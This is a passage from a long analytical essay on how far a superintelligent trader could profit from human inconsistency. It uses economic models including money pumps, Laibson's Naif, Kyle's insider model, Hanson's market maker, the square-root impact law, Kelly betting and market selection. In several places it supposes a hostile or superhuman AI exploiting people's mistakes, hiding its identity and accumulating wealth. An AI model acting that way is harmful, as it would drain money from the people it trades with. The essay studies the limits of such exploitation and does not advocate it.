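Other suggestions were less clear. Some people take out an expensive loan against their salary every month for years, when a few months of thrift would free them from the interest. But this behaviour is consistent if they always care far more about having money two weeks sooner. Habitual gamblers may be paying for excitement, as people do when they see a film, though this doesn't explain the ones who want to stop and can't. As with the customer who paid to go round three cities, an outsider can't easily tell whether someone is being money-pumped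 or buying something they want, so it is hard to test the idea that pumps are common but hidden.

The idea that people spot pumps has the best support, since the volunteers in the experiments spotted them quickly. Loomes and colleagues add that transparent pumps usually occur in confidence tricks, which people can avoid without consistent preferences by following simple rules such as ignoring unsolicited offers. Such a rule also works against a very clever exploiter, as long as the victim can recognize an unsolicited offer. The supermarket data also support the idea that pumps are unprofitable, because a few dollars per cycle leaves a trader little to cover costs.

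Victims who never learn eventually run out of money. Elm Wealth's *Extrapolators Beware the Money Pump* (2026), an article from an investment firm, describes a hypothetical investor, Mr. X, who expects recent price moves to continue. Two traders, Ping and Pong, exploit this by moving a share's price away from its starting point and back again. Mr. X starts with $200 and loses $1.15, or about 0.58%, in the first round. At that rate, he loses half of his money in the first 120 rounds and 99.7% of it after 1,000. Ping and Pong then need another victim, because they can never take more than $200 from him.

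One commenter in the online discussion suggested that an exploiter could use each inconsistency a few times, then move on to another when the victim noticed. This would work only if finding new inconsistencies cost the exploiter less than exploiting them earned. The commenter thought that a hostile AI could probably find inconsistencies faster than people could correct them, but that an AI with that much computing power might have better ways to gain an advantage.

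### Buying because someone else won

An exploiter doesn't have to study each victim if many people make the same mistake. *Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) considers people who look at one earlier buyer of a lottery ticket and buy a ticket themselves if that buyer had a good experience.

Suppose a ticket costs $100 and has an even chance of paying $101 or nothing. Buyers lose $49.50 on average. Half of the potential customers see a winner and buy, so the seller makes an average of $24.75 per potential customer. With fewer winners, the seller would make more on each ticket but sell fewer tickets. If one ticket in ten won, the seller would make about $90 per ticket but only about $9 per potential customer. However the seller arranges the prizes, the profit per potential customer can't exceed a quarter of the ticket price, because a winner has to come out ahead. No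 buyer is certain to lose, so despite the title this isn't a money pump in the strict sense.

Rubinstein and Spiegler show that the same exploitation can happen through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. People see that an earlier buyer profited, so they buy it too. Since the asset produces nothing, all profits come from other traders, and the winners' combined profits can't exceed what the others put in. Rubinstein and Spiegler's 2006 working paper, also called *Money pumps in the market*, adds that the market mechanism itself limits the amount of exploitation.

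### One trader or many

Competition can protect people whom a single trader could easily exploit. In the lecture slides *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, Laibson (2018) imagines someone who thinks that eating an apple will save their life and would pay $10 million for one. This mistake costs them nothing, because shops sell apples to everyone at the same price. But if they believe that only apples from one particular farm will save them, the farmer can charge them a fortune.

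His main example is a man called Naif who has to divide six units of consumption over three days. Each day, Naif gives that day full weight and each later day half weight. On the first day he therefore cares equally about the second and third days, and he expects to feel the same way on the second day. But when the second day comes, he cares twice as much about it as about the third. His satisfaction from each day is the logarithm of what he consumes that day, so each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before.

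| Units for days 1, 2 and 3 | Single trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day, a single trader offers to even out Naif's consumption on the second and third days and keeps the difference. Naif considers the offer just as good as what he has, so he accepts. The next day he is impatient again, and the trader charges him for moving consumption back from the third day to the second. Naif ends up with less on every day than he had at the start, and the trader has about a third of a unit. If Naif had foreseen his change of mind, the trader could not have made anything.

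When traders compete, one who keeps a margin loses Naif's business to another who offers a better deal. In this example, the traders end up exchanging a unit on one day for a unit on any other. Naif still changes his plan in the same two ways, but his total stays at six units and he finishes where he began.

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove a general version of this result. In their model, people can have mistaken beliefs about their own future behaviour, and their preferences can change from one day to the next. Everyone does what seems best to them at the time, trading in competitive markets where prices adjust until supply equals demand. They show that nobody in such an economy makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what they started with, even though a monopolist could exploit some of the same people.

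The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that what someone consumes on one day doesn't affect how much they value consumption on another. This excludes habits and addictions. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* offers a different condition that gives similar protection, and cites work by Gabrieli and Ghosal showing that competitive equilibrium may not exist if preferences over time aren't transitive. Someone with circular preferences has no best choice among the options in the circle, so it isn't clear that the theorem applies to them.

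The result also assumes that trading is free. In *Safety in Markets* (2004), an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson conclude that when trading has a cost, Dutch books are plausible only for people who misjudge their own future behaviour, as Naif does.

### Where competition doesn't help

Competition can prevent Dutch books and still leave people worse off. Suppose Naif starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for the three days. In a competitive market he trades until he has 3, 2 and 1. He still has six units in total, so nobody has taken anything from him. But judged by his preferences on any of the three days, he would have been better off keeping what he had. Laibson shows that a person who foresees the second trade ends up in the same position, unless they can commit in advance.

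Hidden charges can also survive competition. Laibson describes a model that he and Xavier Gabaix published in 2006, in which some bank customers don't expect the fees for extra services. Suppose an account costs $100 a year to run, and half the customers are naive and pay $90 a year in unexpected fees. The bank earns an average of $45 per customer from these fees, so competition pushes the price of an account down to $55. Naive customers pay $145 in all. Careful customers pay $55 and avoid the fees through effort equivalent to perhaps $20.

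An honest rival could charge a flat $100 and warn everyone about the fees. But a customer who understood the warning would do better to stay with the first bank and avoid its fees, at a total cost of $75. The rival gains nothing by educating people, so the fees continue. The bank doesn't get rich from them, because the $45 that each naive customer pays above the cost of running the account subsidizes a careful customer.

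Köszegi and a co-author explain more generally how competition can limit or sometimes eliminate the harm. Firms compete to attract customers whose mistakes are profitable by offering them good terms. Competition may be a more serious obstacle than the victims' learning for anyone hoping to get rich from other people's mistakes, because rivals bid away the profit even when the victims never learn.

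Sellers make extra money from inattentive buyers. In a study Laibson cites, Hossain and Morgan ran 80 auctions on eBay with different shipping charges. They received $7.54 per auction with free shipping and $10.14, including shipping, when they charged $3.99 for it, because bidders did not lower their bids enough to offset the charge. Laibson also calculated that a $29.99 printer would use about $2,400 of ink over four years at the recommended rate. In a survey he cites, only 3% of printer buyers said they knew the cost of ink per page when they bought their printer.

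Adding sellers may not help confused customers much. In another of Laibson's models, customers misjudge each offer at random and take the one that looks best. Each seller can charge more than its costs because its customers are mostly people who overrate what it sells. If the errors follow a bell curve, going from ten sellers to a million reduces the mark-up by only about two-thirds. Sellers in this model profit from confusion, so they have no reason to make their offers easier to compare.

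The strongest claim in this literature appears in a 2012 article by Azevedo and Gottlieb, *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, which cites Laibson and Yariv. Prospect theory models how people actually choose between gambles, giving too much weight to small probabilities and feeling losses more keenly than gains. In practice, these profits are limited because customers can't pay more than they own or can borrow, and a firm can't promise a prize larger than it could pay.

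Competition could sometimes protect people from a superintelligent exploiter even if no rival matched its skill. A rival could protect Naif by offering him one unit on one day for one unit on another, without understanding his impatience or outthinking the first trader. Competition would fail if the exploiter sold something that only it could supply, like the farmer's apples, or contracts so complicated that no one else could work out what they were worth. Rivals couldn't safely undercut a contract they couldn't price. Customers could still refuse to sign anything they didn't understand, but they would then miss good contracts too.

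## How much could a trader who knows the right price take out of a market?

A trader who knows exactly what an asset is worth can profit from anyone who will sell it for less or buy it for more, even if everyone else is consistent. No amount of intelligence could improve on that knowledge, so any limit on this trader's profit must come from outside the trader's mind. Economists have calculated the profit under several assumptions about how prices respond to trades, and it depends heavily on how much other people are willing to trade.

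### One insider among noise traders

*Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (Kyle 1985) gives the standard model. An insider knows what an asset will turn out to be worth. Noise traders, such as a pension fund that needs cash, buy and sell it for reasons unrelated to its worth. Market makers trade with both, and competition among them means they only break even on average. The insider and the noise traders submit their orders at the same time. The market makers set the price after seeing only the net total of these orders, so they can't tell how much of it came from the insider.

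Suppose the asset's value v follows a bell curve with mean p₀ and standard deviation σᵥ. The noise traders' total order follows another, with mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The market makers raise the price by λ for each share of net buying. An insider who orders x shares expects to pay p₀ + λx for each, since the noise orders average zero, and therefore expects a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx)x.

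The insider's expected profit is largest when x = (v − p₀)/2λ, which means the insider buys until its own order has closed half the gap between price and value. The expected profit is then (v − p₀)²/4λ, which averages σᵥ²/4λ over all the values the asset might have.

The market makers set λ so that the price is their best estimate of the value, given the total order. They know that the insider buys β = 1/2λ shares for each dollar of mispricing. The usual formula for estimating one bell-curve quantity from another then gives

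λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²).

Replacing β with 1/(2λ) and solving gives λ = σᵥ/(2σᵤ). The insider's average profit is therefore ½σᵥσᵤ, half the product of the standard deviations of the value and the noise trading.

If the asset's value has a standard deviation of $2 and noise trading has a standard deviation of a million shares, the insider makes $1 million on average. The price then moves by $1 for every million shares. When the asset is worth $2 more than expected, the insider buys a million shares, which pushes the price up by $1, and gains the other $1 on each share. The noise traders lose the same $1 million on average, because their own orders move the price against them.

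The insider in this model already knows the value exactly and trades as well as possible. A cleverer insider could earn more only by learning something else, such as the noise traders' orders. If the insider could predict those orders perfectly and the market makers didn't adjust, its average profit would rise from $1 million to $1.25 million. Doubling the noise trading instead would raise it to $2 million.

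The insider earns more if it can trade all day instead of in a single auction. It places its orders gradually, and the price reaches the true value only at the close. Kyle shows that with continuous trading the expected profit is σᵥσᵤ, exactly twice the single-auction profit, or $2 million in the example.

This assumes that the market makers know how much the insider is likely to know. Suppose they think private information has a standard deviation of $1 when it is really $2. They will move the price by only 50 cents per million shares, and the insider will make $2 million in a single auction. The noise traders lose $500,000 of that, and the market makers lose $1.5 million. A superhuman trader could therefore make a lot of money while nobody suspected it existed, but market makers who kept losing money would soon start to move their prices further in response to orders.

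The proof also shows two ways to make unlimited profits. First, if the market makers had to honour a price they had quoted before seeing any orders, the insider would want to buy an unlimited amount, as the stronger trader did from the logical inductor. Second, if trades moved the price more at some times than at others, a trader could profit without knowing what the asset is worth. Suppose the price moves by $2 per million shares traded in the morning and $1 in the afternoon. A trader who gradually buys 10 million shares in the morning pushes the price up by $20 and pays an average of $10 above the starting price. Selling them in the afternoon lowers the price by only $10, so the trader receives an average of $15 above the starting price and makes $50 million. Trading twice as many shares would make four times as much.

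This scheme is close to a money pump against the whole market, and Kyle uses it to rule out markets that predictably get deeper during the day. Market makers who foresaw the scheme would not set prices that allowed it, but one that mechanically followed a fixed rule might set such prices.

### A market maker that cannot refuse

Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, describes an automated market maker that has to trade with anyone but can't lose more than an amount its sponsor chooses in advance. The sponsor is someone willing to pay for a forecast.

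The market maker displays a probability for each possible outcome, and anyone may change these probabilities. A trader who changed the probability of what actually happened from r to s receives b ln(s/r), where ln is the natural logarithm and b is an amount of money that sets the scale of the market. If s is lower than r, this is negative and the trader has to pay, so traders must put down a deposit beforehand.

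Suppose there are two outcomes, both starting at 50%, and b is $100. One trader raises the probability of the first outcome to 80%, and another then raises it to 99%. If the first outcome happens, the first trader receives 100 × ln(80/50), or $47.00, and the second receives 100 × ln(99/80), or $21.31. The 80% cancels when we add the two payments, so the total is 100 × ln(99/50), or $68.31. The combined winnings of any number of traders depend only on the first and last probabilities. The last can't be higher than 100%, so together they can win at most 100 × ln 2, or $69.31. With n outcomes that start out equally likely, the most they can win is b ln n.

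A trader who knows the answer could collect the whole amount alone but could never collect more. The same rule can be described as selling tickets that pay $1 each if the first outcome happens, at a price that rises with every sale. If that outcome happens, a hundred tickets bought for $62.01 bring a profit of $37.99, and a thousand bought for $930.69 bring $69.31. A million tickets would bring the same $69.31 to the nearest cent, because the later ones cost almost a dollar each.

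The limit rises slowly with the number of outcomes. Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion possible combinations of answers, but a sponsor who set b at $100 would lose at most $2,079 on a market covering all of them.

This guarantee depends on calculating every price exactly, which takes too much computation when there are many related questions. A market maker could use approximate prices instead, but Hanson warns that this might turn its sponsor into a money pump. A user who found a pattern in the approximation's errors could bet one way at the approximate prices and the opposite way through a combination of other bets, and repeat this for as long as the pattern lasted. Hanson adds that the patterns might be hard to find and the gains small for the effort, but neither point would reassure a sponsor facing a superintelligence.

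A market maker that makes mistakes in calculating its prices, and has promised to trade at them, is a bounded agent that a stronger one could pump. Hanson suggests instead using several smaller market makers, each covering a group of questions for which it can calculate prices exactly. Users may profit when these market makers' prices disagree, but the total loss can't exceed the sum of their separate loss limits, even if the users are cleverer than the market makers.

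### What it costs to move the price

No sponsor sets a limit on losses in the stock market. What restrains a large buyer there is price impact, the amount by which its own trades move the price against it. Big investors split a large order into many small ones and execute them over hours or days. Researchers call the whole series a metaorder, and have found that its impact grows roughly with the square root of its size:

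I = Yσ√(Q/V).

Here I is the percentage by which the price has moved when the metaorder is complete, Q is the metaorder's size, and V is the amount of the asset that normally trades in a day. The symbol σ is the asset's daily volatility, the typical size of its daily price changes, and Y is a constant usually not far from 1. *Optimal Trading with Linear Costs* (2012) puts the impact cost of an order for 1% of a day's trading at around 0.2% for an asset with a volatility of 2%.

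Suppose a trader knows that an asset is underpriced by a fraction α. The early part of the order costs less than the later part, because the price hasn't moved far yet. If impact grows with the square root of the amount bought so far, its average over the whole order is two-thirds of its final level. The profit is therefore

Q(α − ⅔Yσ√(Q/V)).

Buying a little more is worthwhile as long as the current impact is smaller than the mispricing. The trader should stop when Yσ√(Q/V) = α, which gives a best trade of

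Q = V(α/Yσ)².

The average cost is then two-thirds of α, so the trader keeps one-third of α on the whole amount, and the profit is

Vα³/(3Y²σ²).

Suppose an asset trades $1 billion a day with a volatility of 2%, and Y is 1. If it is underpriced by 1%, the best trade is a quarter of a day's volume, or $250 million, and the profit is about $830,000. This assumes that the price soon corrects by itself, for example when the company publishes its results, so that the trader can sell without pushing the price down again.

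| Mispricing | Best trade | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $2.5 million | $833 |
| 0.5% | $62.5 million | $104,000 |
| 1% | $250 million | $833,000 |
| 2% | $1 billion | $6.7 million |

The profit grows with the cube of the mispricing, because a larger mispricing allows both a bigger trade and a bigger gain per dollar traded. A trader who finds ten mispricings of 0.1% makes $8,330 in total, about a hundredth of the profit from a single mispricing of 1%.

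A trader who knows the right price can still lose money by underestimating price impact. If Y is really 1 but the trader thinks it is 0.5, they will buy $1 billion of the asset, pay an average of 1.33% in impact to capture a 1% gain, and lose $3.3 million. In general, buying more than 2.25 times the most profitable amount turns the profit into a loss. *The Cost of Misspecifying Price Impact* (Hey et al., 2023) reports a similar asymmetry. Traders who overestimate the cost of large trades give up some profit, but those who underestimate it can lose money even when their forecasts are right.

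In their model, the impact of each trade also fades over time, so a trader whose information will stay secret for a while can earn more by buying gradually. The trader can keep the impact at two-thirds of the mispricing, buying more as the earlier impact fades, and then close the rest of the gap at the end. They estimate from trading records that impact fades over about a fifth of a day. With the same Y, a trader who spreads the purchase over a full day could buy about 3.2 times as much as in the simple calculation and earn about $2.7 million instead of $830,000.

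That estimate of how quickly impact fades is weak, because changing it tenfold worsens the model's fit to the data by less than 2%. *Markets never forget*, a column on the finance site Risk.net, argues that the square-root impact of trades can have lasting effects on prices, which would reduce the benefit of trading patiently. The $830,000 is therefore a rough estimate of the profit, not a hard limit.

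### Does the square-root law hold?

The best evidence comes from *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?* (Sato and Kanazawa, 2024), which examined every trading account in every frequently traded stock on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. Earlier studies mostly relied on records from particular hedge funds, which might not have been typical. The Tokyo data show who placed each order, so the researchers could treat a run of purchases or sales by one trader as a single metaorder.

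They estimated the exponent separately for each stock, where 0.5 would be an exact square root and 1 a straight line. The exchange changed its system in 2015, so they treated each stock before and after the change as separate cases, which gave 2,299 in total. The average exponent was 0.489, and most estimates were close to it. To see how much of the variation was chance, they simulated markets in which the exponent was exactly 0.5. Their method again gave an average of 0.489, with almost as much variation between stocks. They also estimated the exponent for each of 1,293 active traders and found an average of 0.493, though with much more variation.

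The constant Y is less settled, and the profit is inversely proportional to its square. Y averaged 0.84 across the Tokyo stocks, which would raise the $830,000 to about $1.2 million. Across individual traders it averaged 1.5, which would reduce the profit to about $370,000.

*Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (Vasaikar, 2026) tested the law on 178 days of trading in Apple shares and found that a square root fitted the data clearly better than a straight line. This evidence is weaker because it covers one stock and Vasaikar had to guess which anonymous orders belonged together. After correcting for bias, he estimates Y at 0.34. If that is right, the profit in our example would be about $7.2 million, but the most profitable trade would be more than twice the day's volume.

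The formula is unreliable for a trade that large. *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (2021) notes that the law holds only for orders that are small compared with total trading and executed neither very fast nor very slowly. The metaorders that Hey and colleagues studied ranged from 0.01% to 10% of a day's volume and averaged about 0.1%. Even the $250 million trade is outside that range.

The reason the law holds matters too, because a superhuman trader might break the conditions it depends on. Bonart's proposed explanation starts from the fact that a price moving at random typically ends up a distance from its starting point proportional to the square root of the number of steps. An order made up of four times as many small trades would therefore move the price twice as far. *On Bonart's interpretation of the Square-Root Impact Law* (2026) objects that this confuses the typical size of a movement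 with its average. A random walk with no drift tends to end up further from its starting point the longer it runs, but its average movement is zero, and the argument doesn't explain why buying should push the price up instead of down.

*Order Splitting and Liquidity Replenishment Are Jointly Necessary for the Square-Root Law* (2026) removed possible causes of the law one at a time. The law largely disappeared only when traders didn't split their orders or when new offers didn't replace those that a trade had used up. The need for new offers is a problem for an exploiter, because other people would be less willing to keep making them if they suspected that the buyer was never wrong.

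*Diffusive in plain sight* (2026) derives a formula in which price impact shifts from linear to square-root depending on how fast the trader trades and how much information the trades contain. If this is right, measurements from ordinary investors may not apply to a trader with perfect knowledge.

### Why would anyone keep trading?

Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth any amount from nothing to $20, and both sides know that the buyer knows its exact value. If the buyer offers $10, the seller can infer that the share is worth more than $10, and so $15 on average. If the buyer raises the offer to $15, the seller can infer that the share is worth more than $15, and so $17.50 on average. At any price below $20, the seller does better to refuse.

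Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version of this in 1982, the no-trade theorem that Li and Deng started from. It requires that the traders start with the same beliefs and have already made all the trades they want for other reasons, such as insurance. If it is then common knowledge that they are all willing to make a further trade, none of them can expect to gain from it. This holds even if the sellers know only that the buyer knows more than they do.

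People speculate a great deal, so the theorem's conditions clearly don't always hold. Hanson suggests that irrationality may be widespread, or that people may bet to show off their expertise. But others would have an unusually clear reason to be careful with a trader known to be superhuman, so it would have to hide its identity or trade with people who had other reasons to buy and sell.

Hiding helps an informed trader only up to a point, because market makers can protect themselves without knowing which customers are informed. Lawrence Glosten and Paul Milgrom showed how in 1985. In a simple version of their model, customers arrive one at a time, and each buys or sells one share of the drug company from earlier. The share is equally likely to be worth $20 or nothing. One customer in ten knows which, and the rest buy or sell at random.

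If the share is worth $20, 55% of customers will buy, and if it is worthless, 45% will. If the next customer buys, the chance that the share is worth $20 therefore rises from 50% to 55%, so the market maker has to charge $11 to break even. By the same reasoning, it pays only $9 to a customer who sells. In every hundred trades, the ten informed customers gain $9 each and the ninety others lose an average of $1 each.

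An informed buyer who keeps buying pays more for each share. The market maker would charge $11 for the first and about $12 for the second. If nobody else traded in between, the buyer could make at most about $64 in total, however many shares they bought. Other people's sales would lower the price and allow a larger profit.

The gap between the two prices widens as the proportion of informed customers rises. With 20% informed, the market maker charges $12 and pays $8, and with 30% it charges $13 and pays $7. Suppose the uninformed customers will accept an average loss of up to $3 per trade for the convenience of trading at once. If the informed proportion rises above 30%, they leave. Everyone who remains knows the value, so the market maker can't safely sell for less than $20 or pay more than nothing, and trading stops.

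If the other traders leave, the insider's profits stop. A trader with perfect knowledge therefore has to keep its share of the trading small enough that the others stay, which limits its profit. In Kyle's model, the noise traders lose $1 million in every auction and always come back. If they halved their trading instead, the insider's profit would also halve.

Some traders are harder to drive away. A fund that must sell shares to pay pensions will accept a bad price rather than miss the payments, and some people enjoy speculating even though they lose. But they can find cheaper ways to trade. A pension fund could sell directly to another pension fund, or wait until the informed trader's advantage expires.

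### What the best traders have earned

The most impressive trading record that outsiders know much about belongs to the Medallion fund, run by Renaissance Technologies, which the mathematician Jim Simons founded. The fund searches large amounts of data for patterns in prices and trades on them automatically. According to Gregory Zuckerman's history of the firm, *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the fund returned an average of about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018 and made more than $100 billion in trading profits.

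That record is hard to explain if markets are perfectly efficient. But Medallion also limits its size. It has removed its outside investors, and in recent years it has regularly paid out profits to keep its capital at about $10 billion. Greed could explain why the firm turned outsiders away, but not why the staff took out their own money. If the fund could have grown without lowering its returns, they would have earned 66% a year by leaving that money in. The most likely explanation is that it couldn't, because larger trades would have moved prices too far.

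A 66% return on $10 billion is $6.6 billion a year, which equals about 8,000 of our $830,000 trades, or 31 every trading day. The comparison is loose because Medallion borrows to increase its positions and relies on many small advantages instead of a few certain ones. Still, it suggests that profits from superior prediction can be very large but reach a limit well below the size of the market. In 2005 Renaissance opened a fund for outside investors that could hold much more money, and that fund's returns have been far more ordinary.

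Percentage returns can be a misleading measure of a trader's skill. In *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (2015), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen proposed measuring it in dollars instead. They multiply the return a fund earns above a comparable passive investment, before fees, by the fund's size. A fund that beats its benchmark by 10% with $10 million has added $1 million, while one that beats it by 1% with $1 billion has added $10 million.

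Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund, is one example. In his first five years he beat the benchmark by about 2% a month while managing an average of about $40 million. In his last five he beat it by only about 0.2% a month, but the fund had grown to more than $10 billion, so the amount he took from the market rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million.

One study found that mutual funds added an average of about $3.2 million in value a year. The differences between funds lasted for up to ten years, which suggests skill and not just luck. Investors noticed the skill and put more money into the better funds. A talented manager can therefore end up with an ordinary percentage return, because each additional dollar has to go into a less profitable trade.

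These figures are hardly an upper limit for a superintelligence, because they record what human firms have managed with their own knowledge and computers.

### Finding the next mispricing

The limits so far apply to a single opportunity. One reader of Wentworth's story argued that once the AI has corrected one price, it can look for another. A trader who makes $830,000 at a time could become extremely rich by doing it often enough, without making larger trades.

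For a rough estimate of the total, we can assume a stock market that trades $500 billion a day, in which every share is mispriced by 1% each morning and has a daily volatility of 2%. With Y at 1, the trader's profit is 1/1,200 of the volume, or about $417 million a day. Over a year's 252 trading days, that comes to $105 billion, about as much as Medallion's trading profits over three decades. A limit on each trade therefore doesn't imply a small total.

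The assumptions behind that total are generous. The trader would have to buy or sell a quarter of everything traded, every day, without anyone else changing their behaviour. Every share would also have to be mispriced by 1% again each morning, even though the trader had corrected all of the previous day's errors. News and noise traders do create new errors, but these would be smaller if other traders copied the AI's methods or market makers learned from its orders. Halving the errors to 0.5% would cut the annual profit by seven-eighths, to about $13 billion.

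A more intelligent trader could find errors larger than 1%, but volatility limits how large new errors can be every day. Correcting an error moves the price, so a share that typically moves by 2% a day can't have errors much larger than that appear and be corrected daily. If every share were mispriced by 2% each morning, the same formula would give a profit of about $3.3 billion a day, or $840 billion a year. To make that profit, the trader would have to trade as much each day as the whole market normally does, which is far beyond the range in which anyone has tested the formula.

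Errors that take years to correct can be larger. If a trader knew that a company would be worth ten times as much in a decade, its best trade could be to buy the whole company. But it would have to wait for most of the profit, and it could make only as many of these trades as there were badly mispriced companies.

The trader could also look beyond shares, to bonds, currencies, commodities and private deals. Each would add to the total, but each would also have its own price impact and wary counterparties. Opening new markets wouldn't remove the limit either, because a sponsor would have to choose to pay for each forecast. A sponsor who ran a thousand of Hanson's two-outcome markets with b at $100 could lose at most $69,310.

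Other people must lose as much as the trader gains by trading, compared with what they would have had otherwise. If the trader gains $105 billion a year, pension funds, market makers and speculators together are worse off by that amount, which gives them a reason to trade less or to trade elsewhere. The trader could therefore run out of people willing to trade at the wrong price even if the supply of mispricings were practically endless.

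## Could a better predictor end up owning everything?

The last section looked at profits from single trades or single days. A trader who reinvests the winnings can grow rich from a very small advantage, because each gain makes the next bet larger. This suggests that the best predictor could eventually own all the wealth, and in some economic models it does.

### How much to bet

*A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a hypothetical gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before anyone else hears them. The teams are equally matched, so other people still accept bets at even odds. If the wire makes no errors, the gambler can bet all their money on every game and double it each time.

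Now suppose noise on the wire garbles four results in ten, so the gambler is right 60% of the time. Betting everything still gives the highest average result, multiplying the stake by about 6.2 over ten bets. But that average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance of winning all ten bets and ending with 1,024 times the stake, because a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing.

Kelly's solution is to bet a fixed fraction f of current wealth each time. If q is the chance of being right and p the chance of being wrong, wealth grows in the long run by

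G = q log₂(1 + f) + p log₂(1 − f)

doublings per bet. This is largest when f = q − p, or 20% in the example. Each win then multiplies the gambler's wealth by 1.2 and each loss multiplies it by 0.8. G comes to about 0.029, so wealth doubles about every 34 bets.

An online note, *The Kelly Criterion*, considers the same odds for someone who starts with $100 and bets 300 times. Staking $1 each time earns $60 on average. Staking 20% of current wealth each time turns $100 into about $42,000 if the expected 180 bets win. Staking 40% with the same number of wins leaves $48, so a trader with an advantage can still lose money by betting too much.

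The growth depends entirely on reinvestment. Kelly contrasts his gambler with one whose wife lets him bet a dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so his money grows only in a straight line. The Medallion fund also pays out its profits. If it could have kept reinvesting $10 billion at 66% a year, it would have had about $1.6 trillion after ten years.

### What a bit of information is worth

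The figure of 0.029 also measures how much information the gambler gets from the noisy wire. Before the report arrives, the gambler has one bit of uncertainty about the result, as with a fair coin toss. Afterwards, about 0.971 bits remain. The difference is the mutual information between the report and the result, which equals the growth rate of the gambler's wealth.

Barron and Cover extended this to investment in general in *A Bound on the Financial Value of Information* (1988). They proved that extra information raises an investor's best growth rate, in doublings per period, by at most the mutual information, in bits, between that information and the market's outcome. One bit can therefore at most double what the investor would otherwise end up with, even with the best possible method of choosing a portfolio.

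Their proof starts with an investor who holds the best portfolio for growth according to some set of beliefs. If those beliefs are true, the expected ratio of anyone else's wealth to this investor's, after one period, is at most one. A rival can therefore grow faster only if the beliefs are wrong. Barron and Cover show that the rival's advantage is at most the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the believed ones, a standard measure of how far apart they are. For two outcomes with true probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, which the investor believes are equally likely, it is

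0.6 log₂(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits.

This version matters more for a superintelligence, whose advantage may come from better reasoning about public facts instead of a private wire.

Information can also be worth less than the limit. Barron and Cover describe a market with two stocks. The first always keeps its value, while the second is equally likely to lose a half or a quarter of its value. Knowing which loss is coming provides a full bit of information but earns nothing, because nobody should buy the second stock either way. Their model doesn't allow investors to bet on a fall, which is also the problem in the overheated housing market.

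The theorem limits the rate of growth, but the limit can be high if the questions are detailed enough. Someone who knew which of 1,024 equally likely horses would win a race would have ten bits of information, and at fair odds could multiply their money by 1,024 on that race. The limit becomes infinite if the rival gives zero probability to something that can happen, since a bookmaker with that belief would give away tickets on it. But the bookmaker can't pay out more than it owns. Barron and Cover's limit doesn't account for this or for price impact, because they assume returns don't depend on how much the investor bets.

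### When the winnings come from another trader

Models of market selection include the other side's wealth. The market selection hypothesis holds that wealth passes from traders with less accurate beliefs to traders with more accurate ones, who end up owning almost everything and setting the prices. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, showed that this happens among traders who are equally patient. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, proved it for complete markets, in which people can trade claims on every possible event.

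*The Market Organism*, a second paper by Blume and Easley (2006), has a simple example. In each period an event either happens or doesn't. One ticket pays $1 if it happens, and another pays $1 if it doesn't. Every trader consumes the same fraction of its wealth and divides the rest between the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities it assigns to the two outcomes. The price of each ticket is then the average probability traders assign to its outcome, weighted by their wealth.

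Suppose the event's true chance is 0.6. One trader believes this, while another believes the chance is 0.5. When the event happens, the ratio of the better predictor's wealth to the other's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2. When it doesn't, the ratio is multiplied by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. These are the same factors as for Kelly's gambler, so the ratio doubles about every 34 periods.

If the better predictor starts with a millionth of the other's wealth, it needs about 20 doublings to draw level, which takes about 690 periods. Luck could easily make this 400 periods or 1,000. The time depends heavily on how wrong the other trader is:

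| Other trader's belief | Periods to draw level | If each period is a trading day |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 690 | 2.7 years |
| 0.55 | 2,700 | 11 years |
| 0.59 | 67,000 | 265 years |

Halving the traders' error makes the process take about four times as long. A superintelligence would therefore overtake badly mistaken traders quickly, but it could take centuries to overtake traders who were nearly right, unless it could place many separate bets in each period.

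The better predictor's success also slows its growth. At the start, the ticket on the event costs about 50 cents, because the other trader has nearly all the wealth. When the two have equal wealth, the ticket costs 55 cents, and the better predictor's share of total wealth is growing a quarter as fast as it did at first. Later the price approaches 60 cents, and the better predictor has almost nothing left to win.

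Blume and Easley point out that wealth in this example moves exactly as probabilities do when someone learns by Bayes' rule. Each trader is like a hypothesis, and its share of total wealth is like the probability of that hypothesis. If none of the traders is right, the wealth goes to whichever is closest to the truth. A superintelligence could therefore win with imperfect beliefs, as long as they were closer to the truth than everyone else's.

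### Why the losers may keep their wealth

The losers in this theory lose their future income as well as their savings. Blume and Easley assume that every trader receives some income in every period, yet a trader who is driven out ends up consuming almost nothing. This is possible because complete markets let people sell claims on all their future income. Real workers can't sell all their future wages, and lenders usually stop lending to them long before they owe that much, so they can start saving again next month however badly they invest.

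Many other claims don't exist either. Two people may disagree about whether a particular drug will work, but if nobody sells a contract on the question, the one who is wrong loses nothing to the one who is right. Blume and Easley found that market selection can fail in incomplete markets, where survival may also depend on people's attitudes to risk. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that when people disagree, restrictions such as borrowing limits and trading costs are sometimes desirable.

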